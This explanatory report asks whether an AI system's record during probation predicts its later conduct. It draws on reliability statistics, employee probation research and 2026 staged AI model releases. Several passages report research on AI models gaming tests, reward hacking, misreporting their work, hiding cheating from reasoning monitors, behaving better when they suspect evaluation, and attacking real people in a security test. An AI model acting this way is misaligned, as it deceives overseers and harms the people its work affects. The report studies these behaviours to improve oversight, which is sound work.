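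*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts the perhaps 1,000 test flights made before an aircraft is certified with the more than 62 million flights that Airbus A320s had already made. The tests can't support a claim of reliability over millions of flights, but combined with confidence from careful development, they can support one for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. Six months without failures then supports a claim about the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

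In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator of driverless cars is 80% confident from simulations and track tests that its car is effectively free of dangerous faults over a short trial. The operator wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each new stretch of driving. It can therefore plan three times as much driving as its cars have already completed without a mishap. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, the operator can plan another 39, or about 4.3 months for nine cars.

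The factor of three comes from the worst case that fits the operator's beliefs. Suppose the 20% doubt is justified, and the car has a fault with a 40% chance of causing a mishap in any vehicle-month:

1. The chance of a clean first month is 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.60) = 0.92.
2. After a clean month, the probability that the car has the fault falls from 20% to 0.12/0.92, or 13%.
3. A faulty car has a 1 − 0.60³ = 78% chance of a mishap in the next three vehicle-months.
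4. The risk in that stretch is therefore 13% of 78%, or about 10%.

A more frequent fault would probably have appeared in the first month, and a rarer one would be less likely to occur in the next three months, so neither gives a noticeably higher risk.

If the pension office had the same confidence and accepted the same risk, 600 letters without a serious mistake, such as paying the wrong person, would support another 1,800. Those would last nine weeks at 200 letters a week but less than two at 1,000. Faster growth uses up the allowance sooner, so the office has less time to learn of a mistake before the next decision. Bishop and colleagues show that if an operator adds cars at a steady rate, an allowance of three times the driving already done lasts only as long as that driving took.

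This is a good argument for increasing exposure gradually, and it shows how large each step can be. But it relies heavily on the operator's confidence at the start. No earlier record supports the first month, so its risk could be as high as the full 20%. That is a strong reason to have a safety driver in the car, or a clerk reading every draft, during the first stage. For a 99% chance of no mishap instead of 90%, the operator would need to start 98% confident to justify tripling the record. Even a step of a fifth of the existing record would require 86% confidence.

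Developers have been badly overconfident about reliability before. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Strigini (2025) shows how a little doubt can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but think it could be one in 100 if they are wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. Careful early use is valuable mainly because it reduces that doubt.

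It is also unclear how an office could justify 80% confidence in a language model. Bishop and colleagues consider freedom from dangerous faults plausible for simple safety mechanisms in controlled places such as mines, but not for the full control system of a car on public roads. For such cars, they use their method only as an approximation for a short early period. The pension system will certainly make some mistakes, so the office could use the method only for a narrow class of serious ones. In the method's present form, any mishap causes a total loss of confidence.

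### Checking published thresholds

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four levels of trust for AI agents that help release software. An agent starts by making recommendations, then acts with human approval, then acts alone within narrow limits, and finally has almost full control, subject to continuous audit and a kill switch. The table shows the minimum record needed for each promotion.

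| Promotion | Weakest passing record | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| To acting with approval | 26 of 30 recommendations correct (at least 85%) | 28% |
| To narrow autonomy | 45 of 50 actions in line with human approval (90%) | 20% |
| To almost full control | 95 of 100 deployments successful (95%) | 10% |
| | No policy violations in the same 100 | 3% |

An agent could reach the highest level while failing in one deployment in ten. An agent that breaks a policy in 1% of deployments would have a 37% chance of completing the final stage's 100 deployments without a violation. To rule out a violation rate above 1%, the final stage would need 300 clean deployments.

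The first threshold is easier to defend than the last. An agent that has earned its first promotion still needs a person to approve each action, so a 28% error rate wastes time but need not harm users. At the top level, the agent changes live software by itself. A kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem, even if most bad releases can be reversed quickly. In their case study, Baqar and colleagues describe the agent's progress by date, with two weeks at the first level, two at the second and four at the third, but elapsed time alone is weak evidence.

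Spinnaker's guide recommends that a canary release have at least 50 readings of each measure and a pass mark of 95. One reading can summarise thousands of requests, so 50 readings may cover far more than 50 requests. The pass mark is an overall score across several measures, so it doesn't imply 95% confidence or a 5% failure rate.

California sets a minimum test distance for driverless vehicles under new rules that Mishra (2026) reported in April. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to operate commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

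Driving 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above one crash in about 17,000 miles. American drivers have one reported crash in about 526,000 miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. A car that crashed ten times as often would have a 15% chance of completing both phases, 100,000 miles in all, without a crash. A heavy truck must drive a million miles, which is still less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that it crashes no more often than the average for all vehicles.

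The mileage is therefore useful as a minimum that keeps out manufacturers with hardly any experience, but it does not prove safety. The rules also require a structured safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Inside Global Tech notes that the state can revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that term, which leaves much to the regulator's judgment.

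### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that cases are independent and that the system and the work it receives stay the same. Each assumption often fails in practice, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the calculated one.

AI systems tend to make the same mistake on similar cases. Suppose the 600 letters contain only 60 different questions, each asked ten times, and the system gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. The office then has 60 independent cases, and its upper bound is about 5% instead of 0.5%. Real letters fall somewhere in between. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents in digital workspaces, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its 76 source tasks. It keeps all the cases from a task together so that variations on one task do not count as separate evidence. The pension office could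 do the same by grouping letters that ask the same question.

If the system is updated weekly, each version has a record of only 50 letters. Restarting the count after every small correction would waste useful evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage. Zhao, Robu and colleagues also had to account for updates in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), which used 51 months of Waymo's test data, collected while the company kept updating its software. They studied the trend in how often human drivers took over, using models in which reliability changes as engineers fix faults.

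Earlier results can still count if there is good evidence that an update has not made the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several methods for combining old and new records on this basis. An office could gather such evidence by running the new version on all the letters that the old one answered. This would show whether the update had broken anything that used to work, but it would miss any new fault that those letters don't trigger.

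The work may also change. Suppose 30 of the 600 letters were disputed claims and the system answered them all correctly. The upper bound on the error rate for disputed claims alone is nearly 10%. If a change in the law raises these claims to 30% of all letters, mistakes on them could affect almost 3% of all letters, even though the office's original bound for all letters was 0.5%. Bishop and colleagues give the example of cars tested only in summer, whose record is a poor guide to their performance in winter.

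*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a system's record in one setting counts in a new one. In its example, assessors start 80% confident that a driverless vehicle meets its safety target. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, a cautious calculation raises their confidence to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 scenarios without failure from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, even though the new setting has fewer adverse conditions. More driving in the old setting would add very little, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the old record applies.

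The arithmetic has the same weakness if the system itself behaves differently once its restrictions are lifted, because more observations under supervision would not reveal the change.

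## Whether conduct during probation predicts conduct afterwards

The fourth premise in the case for probation is that a system that does well under restrictions will continue to do well without them. Employers make the same assumption about new staff. The restrictions on staff end on a date set in advance, so economists can compare how people behave before and after it.

### Sorting and motivating

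Economists say employee probation has two functions. It lets the employer watch new workers for a while and keep the ones who suit the job, and it gives workers a strong reason to work hard while their employer can easily dismiss them. These functions conflict, because choosing whom to keep relies on people behaving as they will later, but the threat of dismissal makes them behave better than they otherwise would.

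Suppose the pension office hires 100 clerks. Seventy are careful by habit and make mistakes in 2% of letters, and ten are careless and make mistakes in 10%. The other 20 are careful while their jobs depend on it and careless once their jobs are safe. During probation, the office identifies the ten careless clerks and lets them go. The 90 who stay made mistakes in 2% of their letters during probation, but their error rate then rises to 3.8%. Reading more letters during probation would not have identified the 20, because they were doing as well as the 70.

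The office could forecast better if the clerks believed that their early record had no consequences. All 30 potentially careless clerks would then show their habits, but pensioners would receive more wrong letters in the meantime.

A good record can also mislead even if nobody's conduct changes. Suppose half of all new clerks make mistakes in 2% of letters and half in 6%, and the office keeps anyone who makes no more than three mistakes in 100 letters. About 14% of those who pass come from the worse half. On average, the clerks who pass made mistakes in 1.7% of their letters on probation and will make mistakes in 2.6% afterwards, because some of them were lucky. A longer trial largely fixes this. If the office reads 400 letters from each clerk and allows 14 mistakes, only about 2% of those who pass come from the worse half.

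An AI system can also do well on probation by luck. If an office tries ten systems on 600 letters each, and all ten have a true error rate of 2%, the one with the best record will make about seven mistakes instead of 12. The office will buy it expecting an error rate of 1.2% and get 2%. So a decline after probation does not prove that a worker or a system behaved differently while on trial. To show that, researchers need to find a sudden change when the restrictions end.

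### Absence at an Italian bank

Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, found such a change. They tracked the weekly absences of 545 men and 313 women during their first year at a large Italian bank, which hired them for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. These workers had no protection against dismissal during their first 12 weeks.

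Absence rose significantly once the protection began, particularly among the men. Ichino and Riphahn's 2001 working paper, an earlier version of the study, reports that days of absence per week more than doubled across the whole group.

Ichino and Riphahn considered two other explanations for the rise in absence. New staff might be absent less often at first to help their careers, or they might gradually learn how much absence their colleagues considered normal. Either would produce a smooth rise as people spent longer at the bank. The data instead showed a jump when the protection began, so they attribute the rise to the protection itself. A flu season or a new company policy is also an unlikely cause, because the bank hired these people over two years and they finished their twelfth week on many different dates.

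Attendance is only one part of doing a job well, and some of the increase in absence may have been reasonable. A clerk who came to work with a fever in week eight might sensibly stay at home with one in week 20. The study also covers only one bank in the 1990s. But whatever people's reasons were, early absence was a poor guide to later absence. A manager who planned the year's staffing from the first 12 weeks would have been short of people from the fourth month.

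### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may pick up signs that somebody is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the model's suspicion can be right or wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

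A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or accept it and carry on as before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator reviews transcripts of automated safety audits using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, both earlier models.

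The 43% figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A model that suspects a test would count towards it whether it then checked a payment twice or didn't check it at all. cheema complains that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of the effect, although the company accepts that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its assessment. In its written principles, Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing or observing them.

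A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Some attempts began with a line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of attempts to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

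Fable 5.2 cheated almost five times as much in unlabelled work as in the labelled test, so an organisation that judged it by the test would have underestimated its cheating. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' research, and the author calls it very tentative. It is still relevant to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

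The same author found a second reason to distrust a clean record. On a wider set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited an unintended weakness in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. The author's impression was that the two models misreport their work and exploit poor scoring about equally often, and that the newer Fable 5.2 does better mainly where the temptation is easy to recognise.

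### Worse in tests than at work

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. The tests were long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen matched these tasks with decisions from real use that required a similar judgment.

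They then varied what the instructions revealed. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. One plausible explanation is that an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence will continue past a warning it would have heeded in real use.

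The two studies disagree on whether a bare announcement matters. They used different models and tasks, and peralice's line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which may have revealed part of its purpose. Together they give an organisation little basis for a standard correction, such as assuming that a system will behave somewhat worse after probation, because it may behave better.

A model can also be dangerous when it wrongly suspects that a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked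 directly, it said this would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. They therefore recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to have thought that nothing was real. A pension office should treat a bad draft from a trial the same way.

Probation has an advantage over laboratory tests in predicting later conduct, because its cases are real. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports on research that translated models' internal activity into words. The models showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. Similarly, when OpenAI replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 took them for tests about as rarely as it did live traffic.

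A real letter that arrives in week three looks much like one that arrives in week 30. If the system keeps no memory from one letter to the next, it can tell the two apart only by something in its instructions, its tools or the letter itself. The office can remove many of these signs, for example by leaving the word "pilot" out of the instructions and keeping clerks' corrections out of any file the system reads.

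Some differences between probation and later use can't be removed. Once the clerks stop approving every draft, the system may gain the power to send letters or change payments, and it must know it has this power to use it. The trial record can't show how the system behaves with a power it didn't yet have. This would be a problem even if the model never suspected it was being tested.

Some conduct also takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before letting agents based on an earlier Mythos model work more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use, partly because long tasks involving several connected systems are hard to test in a day. An agent's conduct during a probation period spent on short,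 separate letters would be a poor guide to how it later manages a pensioner's whole case for months.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

A trial can also miss faults that arise only when several copies of a system work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

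Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that treated the test cases specially. If they could not complete the task, they were to stop and explain why. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a dishonest one could make its code return the wrong answer.

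When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file of its teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. The cheating rate was 4% when the file contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat.

Models varied a great deal. One experiment changed the number of accepted cheats that agents from three OpenAI models could see:

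| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Suppose an organisation puts a single agent on probation, and it cheats 4% of the time. Testing that agent on another 10,000 problems would make the 4% estimate more precise but provide no information about the 94%. If the organisation then sets 16 such agents to work side by side, and each independently has a 4% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 48%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, the other agents will see it in the next round.

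Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the work also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The acceptance label and the code probably both encourage copying, since the label suggests that the cheat is allowed and the code shows a method that works when every honest solution has failed.

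The timing of a warning mattered. When an honest agent warned the team in its chat about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the cheat already had an "accepted" label, 82% cheated after the same warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings reach the team before then.

The agents' instructions could also prompt the first cheat. Of 68 agents working alone with an empty file, 30 cheated when told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only four of 68 agents working in teams cheated when the file was empty and their instructions left this out. An office should therefore be cautious about telling a system what score it needs to pass probation, because this could change the conduct that the trial is supposed to measure.

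Cheating carried over to new work in some conditions but not in others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each case in a new conversation may therefore reduce how much cheating carries over, at least when agents pass on only short notes.

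These experiments used only programming problems, each with one impossible test, and most of the agents came from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researcher also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheats can arise without such help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group in which one agent found a weakness in the grading. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, and agents that browsed it for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead.

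This spread is harder to measure in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that its strength "is not yet clear", because agents that encountered other agents' bad ideas may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because the researcher controlled what each agent saw. They are good evidence that identical models can behave differently when among other agents, though the 94% figure may not hold for other kinds of work.

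An organisation that plans to use a team of agents should therefore put the team on probation. The pension office would need an intermediate stage in which several copies draft letters and read the same file of approved replies, while clerks still check every draft.

### How far the comparison with employees goes

The bank's staff had salaries to protect, which a model does not, and the bank's data offer no evidence that software would react to the end of probation. But training could produce a similar pattern, even if the model doesn't want anything. Developers score a model's responses and adjust it to produce more of those that score well. If they mostly score it in situations that look like tests, they reinforce good conduct there and may leave its conduct elsewhere much as it was.

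Vaid cites an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models with a penalty whenever their written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training, the models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. The result is a reason to take the worry seriously, although none of this evidence concerns a model whose conduct became worse because a probation period had ended.

The supplier resembles the bank's new staff more closely than the model does, because it has a contract to win. During the trial it may assign its best engineers, resolve every complaint overnight and run the most expensive version of its model. Once the customer has signed, it has a reason to cut spending. Michelle Mello's warning about Utah, that a vendor may alter a system after an institution has accepted it, applies here. The office can guard against some of this by requiring the supplier to name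 the model version it uses and announce any change.

The office can also test an AI system in a way that it could not test a clerk. It can run the same version twice on all 600 letters, once with the normal instructions and once with an added line saying that the system is on trial. Suppose ten letters go wrong in only one of the two runs, nine of them without the line and one with it. If the line made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the office would have good reason to think that the system makes fewer mistakes when it is told it is on trial. But the experiment covers only the cues that the office thinks to add. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that what the model infers about a test's purpose can matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested.

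Rerunning old work can also help after probation. If errors rise in week 13, the office can give the system the letters from week three again. If it now makes more mistakes on them, the model, its instructions or its tools have probably changed. If it does as well as before, the new letters are probably harder. A bank can't repeat a clerk's first month to find out why she has started missing work. For a full comparison, the office also needs access to the old version, which a supplier may not offer unless the contract requires it.

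Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did in its audits. This can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even if it never says so. Inspection is still far from a reliable way to predict conduct, because even when it correctly shows that a model suspects a test, it doesn't show how the model would have acted without that suspicion.

Being easy to copy also has a drawback. If a new instruction or power makes a model careless, every copy can become careless at once, which puts all 1,000 letters a week at risk. When 20 of the office's 90 clerks become careless, the other 70 still work as they did before.

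### Checks that never stop

If behaviour might change when the checks end, the office can keep checking indefinitely. Each week it checks a few finished letters chosen at random, and it still does so in the third year. The system's work is then never certain to go unread, so good behaviour remains worthwhile.

Unannounced checks are easier to arrange with software than with staff, who tend to notice when an inspector is in the building. The office can choose its sample after the system has finished drafting, so nothing in a letter can show the system beforehand whether someone will check it. Real letters are also better than invented ones, which the system might recognise as a test.

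Companies already combine evidence from deployment with evidence from tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad conduct. It discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or whether a test's results hold outside it.

Staff at the Italian bank started staying away when the bank could no longer easily dismiss them for it, even though it recorded absences throughout the year. Checks keep people careful only if somebody can still act on the results. The office must likewise remain able to reduce an AI system's share of the letters or withdraw the system. Otherwise, the checks will record any decline in its work but do nothing to stop it.

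The reply also depends on checkers being able to recognise bad work, which may become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's accompanying article, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), stresses that developers can't yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. In a team of agents, a checker that wrongly approves a piece of bad work may also give the others an example to copy.

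Random checks are weakest against rare, serious mistakes. If the office checks one letter in 20, it has a 95% chance of missing any particular mistake. Even when it catches one, the system has already sent the letter. The checks can reveal a general decline within weeks, but they can't prevent the first bad payment the system makes with a power it didn't have during probation.

The office can therefore rely less on the fourth premise where mistakes are frequent enough to show up in a sample and easy enough to correct. If a letter gives the wrong office hours, the office can apologise and send a corrected one. A good record of answering letters is not enough to justify letting the system close pension accounts without a clerk's approval. The office first needs better evidence, such as a separate trial in which the system proposes closures and a clerk decides.

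## How AI labs stage their releases

Before the pension office lets its system close accounts without a clerk, someone has to decide that the system's record is good enough. Probation works only if that person bases the decision on the record, which is the last of the five premises. AI labs face the same decision whenever they release a model to selected users before the public. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limited the first release of a powerful model.

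A lab may release a model to a few users first to keep a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it, or to find out whether the model works reliably. These aims call for different early users. To limit misuse, the lab should choose people it trusts, such as a hospital's security team. To measure reliability, it should choose people who resemble the eventual users, because a model that serves security experts well may still mislead a student. Trusted users are also a poor test of the safeguards against misuse, since few will try to get around them.

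The 2026 releases were staged mainly because of concerns about misuse. A stage can help prevent misuse without the laboratory learning much about the system's reliability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a scheme giving selected organisations access to the model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners, which were to test the model against their own products and look for weaknesses. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offered it to approved organisations. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first.

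Mythos is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at finding security flaws that software makers needed time to prepare. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported limiting access to security researchers.

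The number of software flaws a model finds is evidence of its ability and justifies caution about who gets access to it, but is weak evidence of reliability without a count of false reports. If the model reports 1,000 flaws and engineers confirm 300, a large company can pay people to sort through the list, but a volunteer who maintains one open-source program may be worse off than before.

Anthropic kept access to Mythos restricted after the preview. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, then limited Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The public gets the Fable models, which in version 5.2 differ from Mythos only in their safeguards, so "Mythos" now names a permanent level of access.

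In June, the US Commerce Department interrupted this limited access by barring foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI vets users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes it as a framework based on identity and trust that gives verified defenders more of GPT-5.5's security abilities. OpenAI gives the example of a security team that requests a working attack on a public flaw to confirm that its repair works. An ordinary user who makes this request gets a warning or a refusal, but OpenAI treats it as a defensive task for users in the programme. Verified professionals could also try GPT-5.5-Cyber, the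 most permissive version, in a limited preview.

This resembles a licence more than a probation period, because the user has to qualify and the restriction stays in place for everyone else however well the model performs.

In June 2026, OpenAI widened the programme by letting approved security vendors build the less restricted GPT-5.5 into the products and services they sell (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). One vendor may serve thousands of customers, so the number of approved organisations is no longer a good measure of exposure.

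### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The partners could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or connect them to their own software. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) go further in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reporting that the government had to clear each customer first.

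OpenAI's announcement, unlike the Mythos one, listed learning about the product as one purpose of the stage. The product's safeguards can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and they sometimes block legitimate security work because it looks like an attack. OpenAI wanted to find out how often the safeguards disrupted normal work. Trusted partners are well suited to testing this because, if they are as trustworthy as OpenAI believes, almost every block on their requests is a false alarm.

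OpenAI published its main safety results on the day the preview began, in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's request, though it rarely did. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations using Sol to forecast how it would behave. It expected about as much forbidden content overall as with GPT-5.5, with forbidden sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and forbidden answers on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content still met its "safety bar", but didn't give a figure for that bar.

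The preview was a poor test of those forecasts, because they were about ChatGPT and the partners were using Codex and their own software. OpenAI expected Sol to break its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, it would take about 35,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. The partners could easily generate that many, but probably while writing code, when harassment seldom comes up. They were much better placed to notice a coding agent overstepping its instructions.

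OpenAI also could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model. It had changed its method since publishing the GPT-5.5 card, so the old estimates were not comparable with what later happened in use.

The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the release followed further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings between officials and OpenAI. The company had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' source said that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

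Both accounts could be partly right. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to build a framework for vetting new models, but ruled out compulsory licensing. The framework didn't yet exist when GPT-5.6 was ready. OpenAI could legally have refused the request to delay, though the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models that month had shown that the government could take other action. The restricted stage began because officials requested it, and ended after talks with them.

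At general release, OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, according to IT Brief UK. That figure doesn't show how much legitimate work the safeguards also blocked, which was the question in the preview. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, safeguards that stopped 90 of them and blocked 0.1% of everything else would also block about 1,000 legitimate requests. OpenAI softened the effect of such blocks by letting people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

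### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google followed a similar pattern in the autumn. In September, it started the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the program as a way to give trusted customers, government agencies and security partners advanced models for finding and fixing flaws. On 28 October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to some of these defenders.

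KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) sets out the programme's conditions. Applicants go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they must log its use and can't share their access. Google said it started this way because it was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models and wanted to keep adjusting its safeguards.

Google published figures on reliability as well as ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon, the model released two weeks earlier. In Google's own coding environments, serious alerts about the model acting against its developers' intentions fell by almost 80%. No attack succeeded in a test of prompt injection, in which attackers use hidden instructions to try to take control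 of a model. That 0.0% success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because by the rule of three, even 1,000 failed attacks would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3%.

These figures came out on the first day of the restricted stage, so they can't include anything the defenders found. KIberblick also points out that nobody outside the programme could check them while access was closed.

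On 10 November, 13 days after the first release, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (Newzroom dot Africa, 2026) describes Google's reported results from those 13 days. Google's researchers had used Carbon to show that attackers could exploit two known bugs, which led to a "critical" rating for both. In another project, teams found previously unknown flaws in under two hours. On an internal benchmark, Google's automated security system found every flaw when it used Carbon, and 95% of the flaws it then confirmed were real.

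These are good reasons for defenders to want the model, but they are less useful for judging whether the safeguard adjustments had worked, which was partly why Google held the model back.

Google may also have seen little of what its partners did. KIberblick reports that partners who use the model as a managed service can choose to have Google retain none of their data. Security teams have good reason to want this, because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws. But Google then has no conversations to check for Carbon's mistakes and has to rely on what partners report.

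### Comparing the stages with probation

| Release | First users | Main figures or examples published | How the stage ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected companies and open-source maintainers | Number of serious flaws found | Later Mythos models also restricted |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Answers at each level of access | No planned end |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners known to the US government | Safety tests and forecasts; later, amount of harmful activity blocked | Public release after 13 days |
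| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected defenders | Safety and ability tests; later, security work | Public release after 13 days |

All four limited exposure, at least at first. Their separate performance records are much weaker. A restricted stage should produce its own results, but most of the figures in the table come from tests the laboratory ran beforehand. This is normal for system cards. OpenAI (2026) explains in its GPT-5.5 card that results in such cards come from offline evaluations unless the card notes otherwise.

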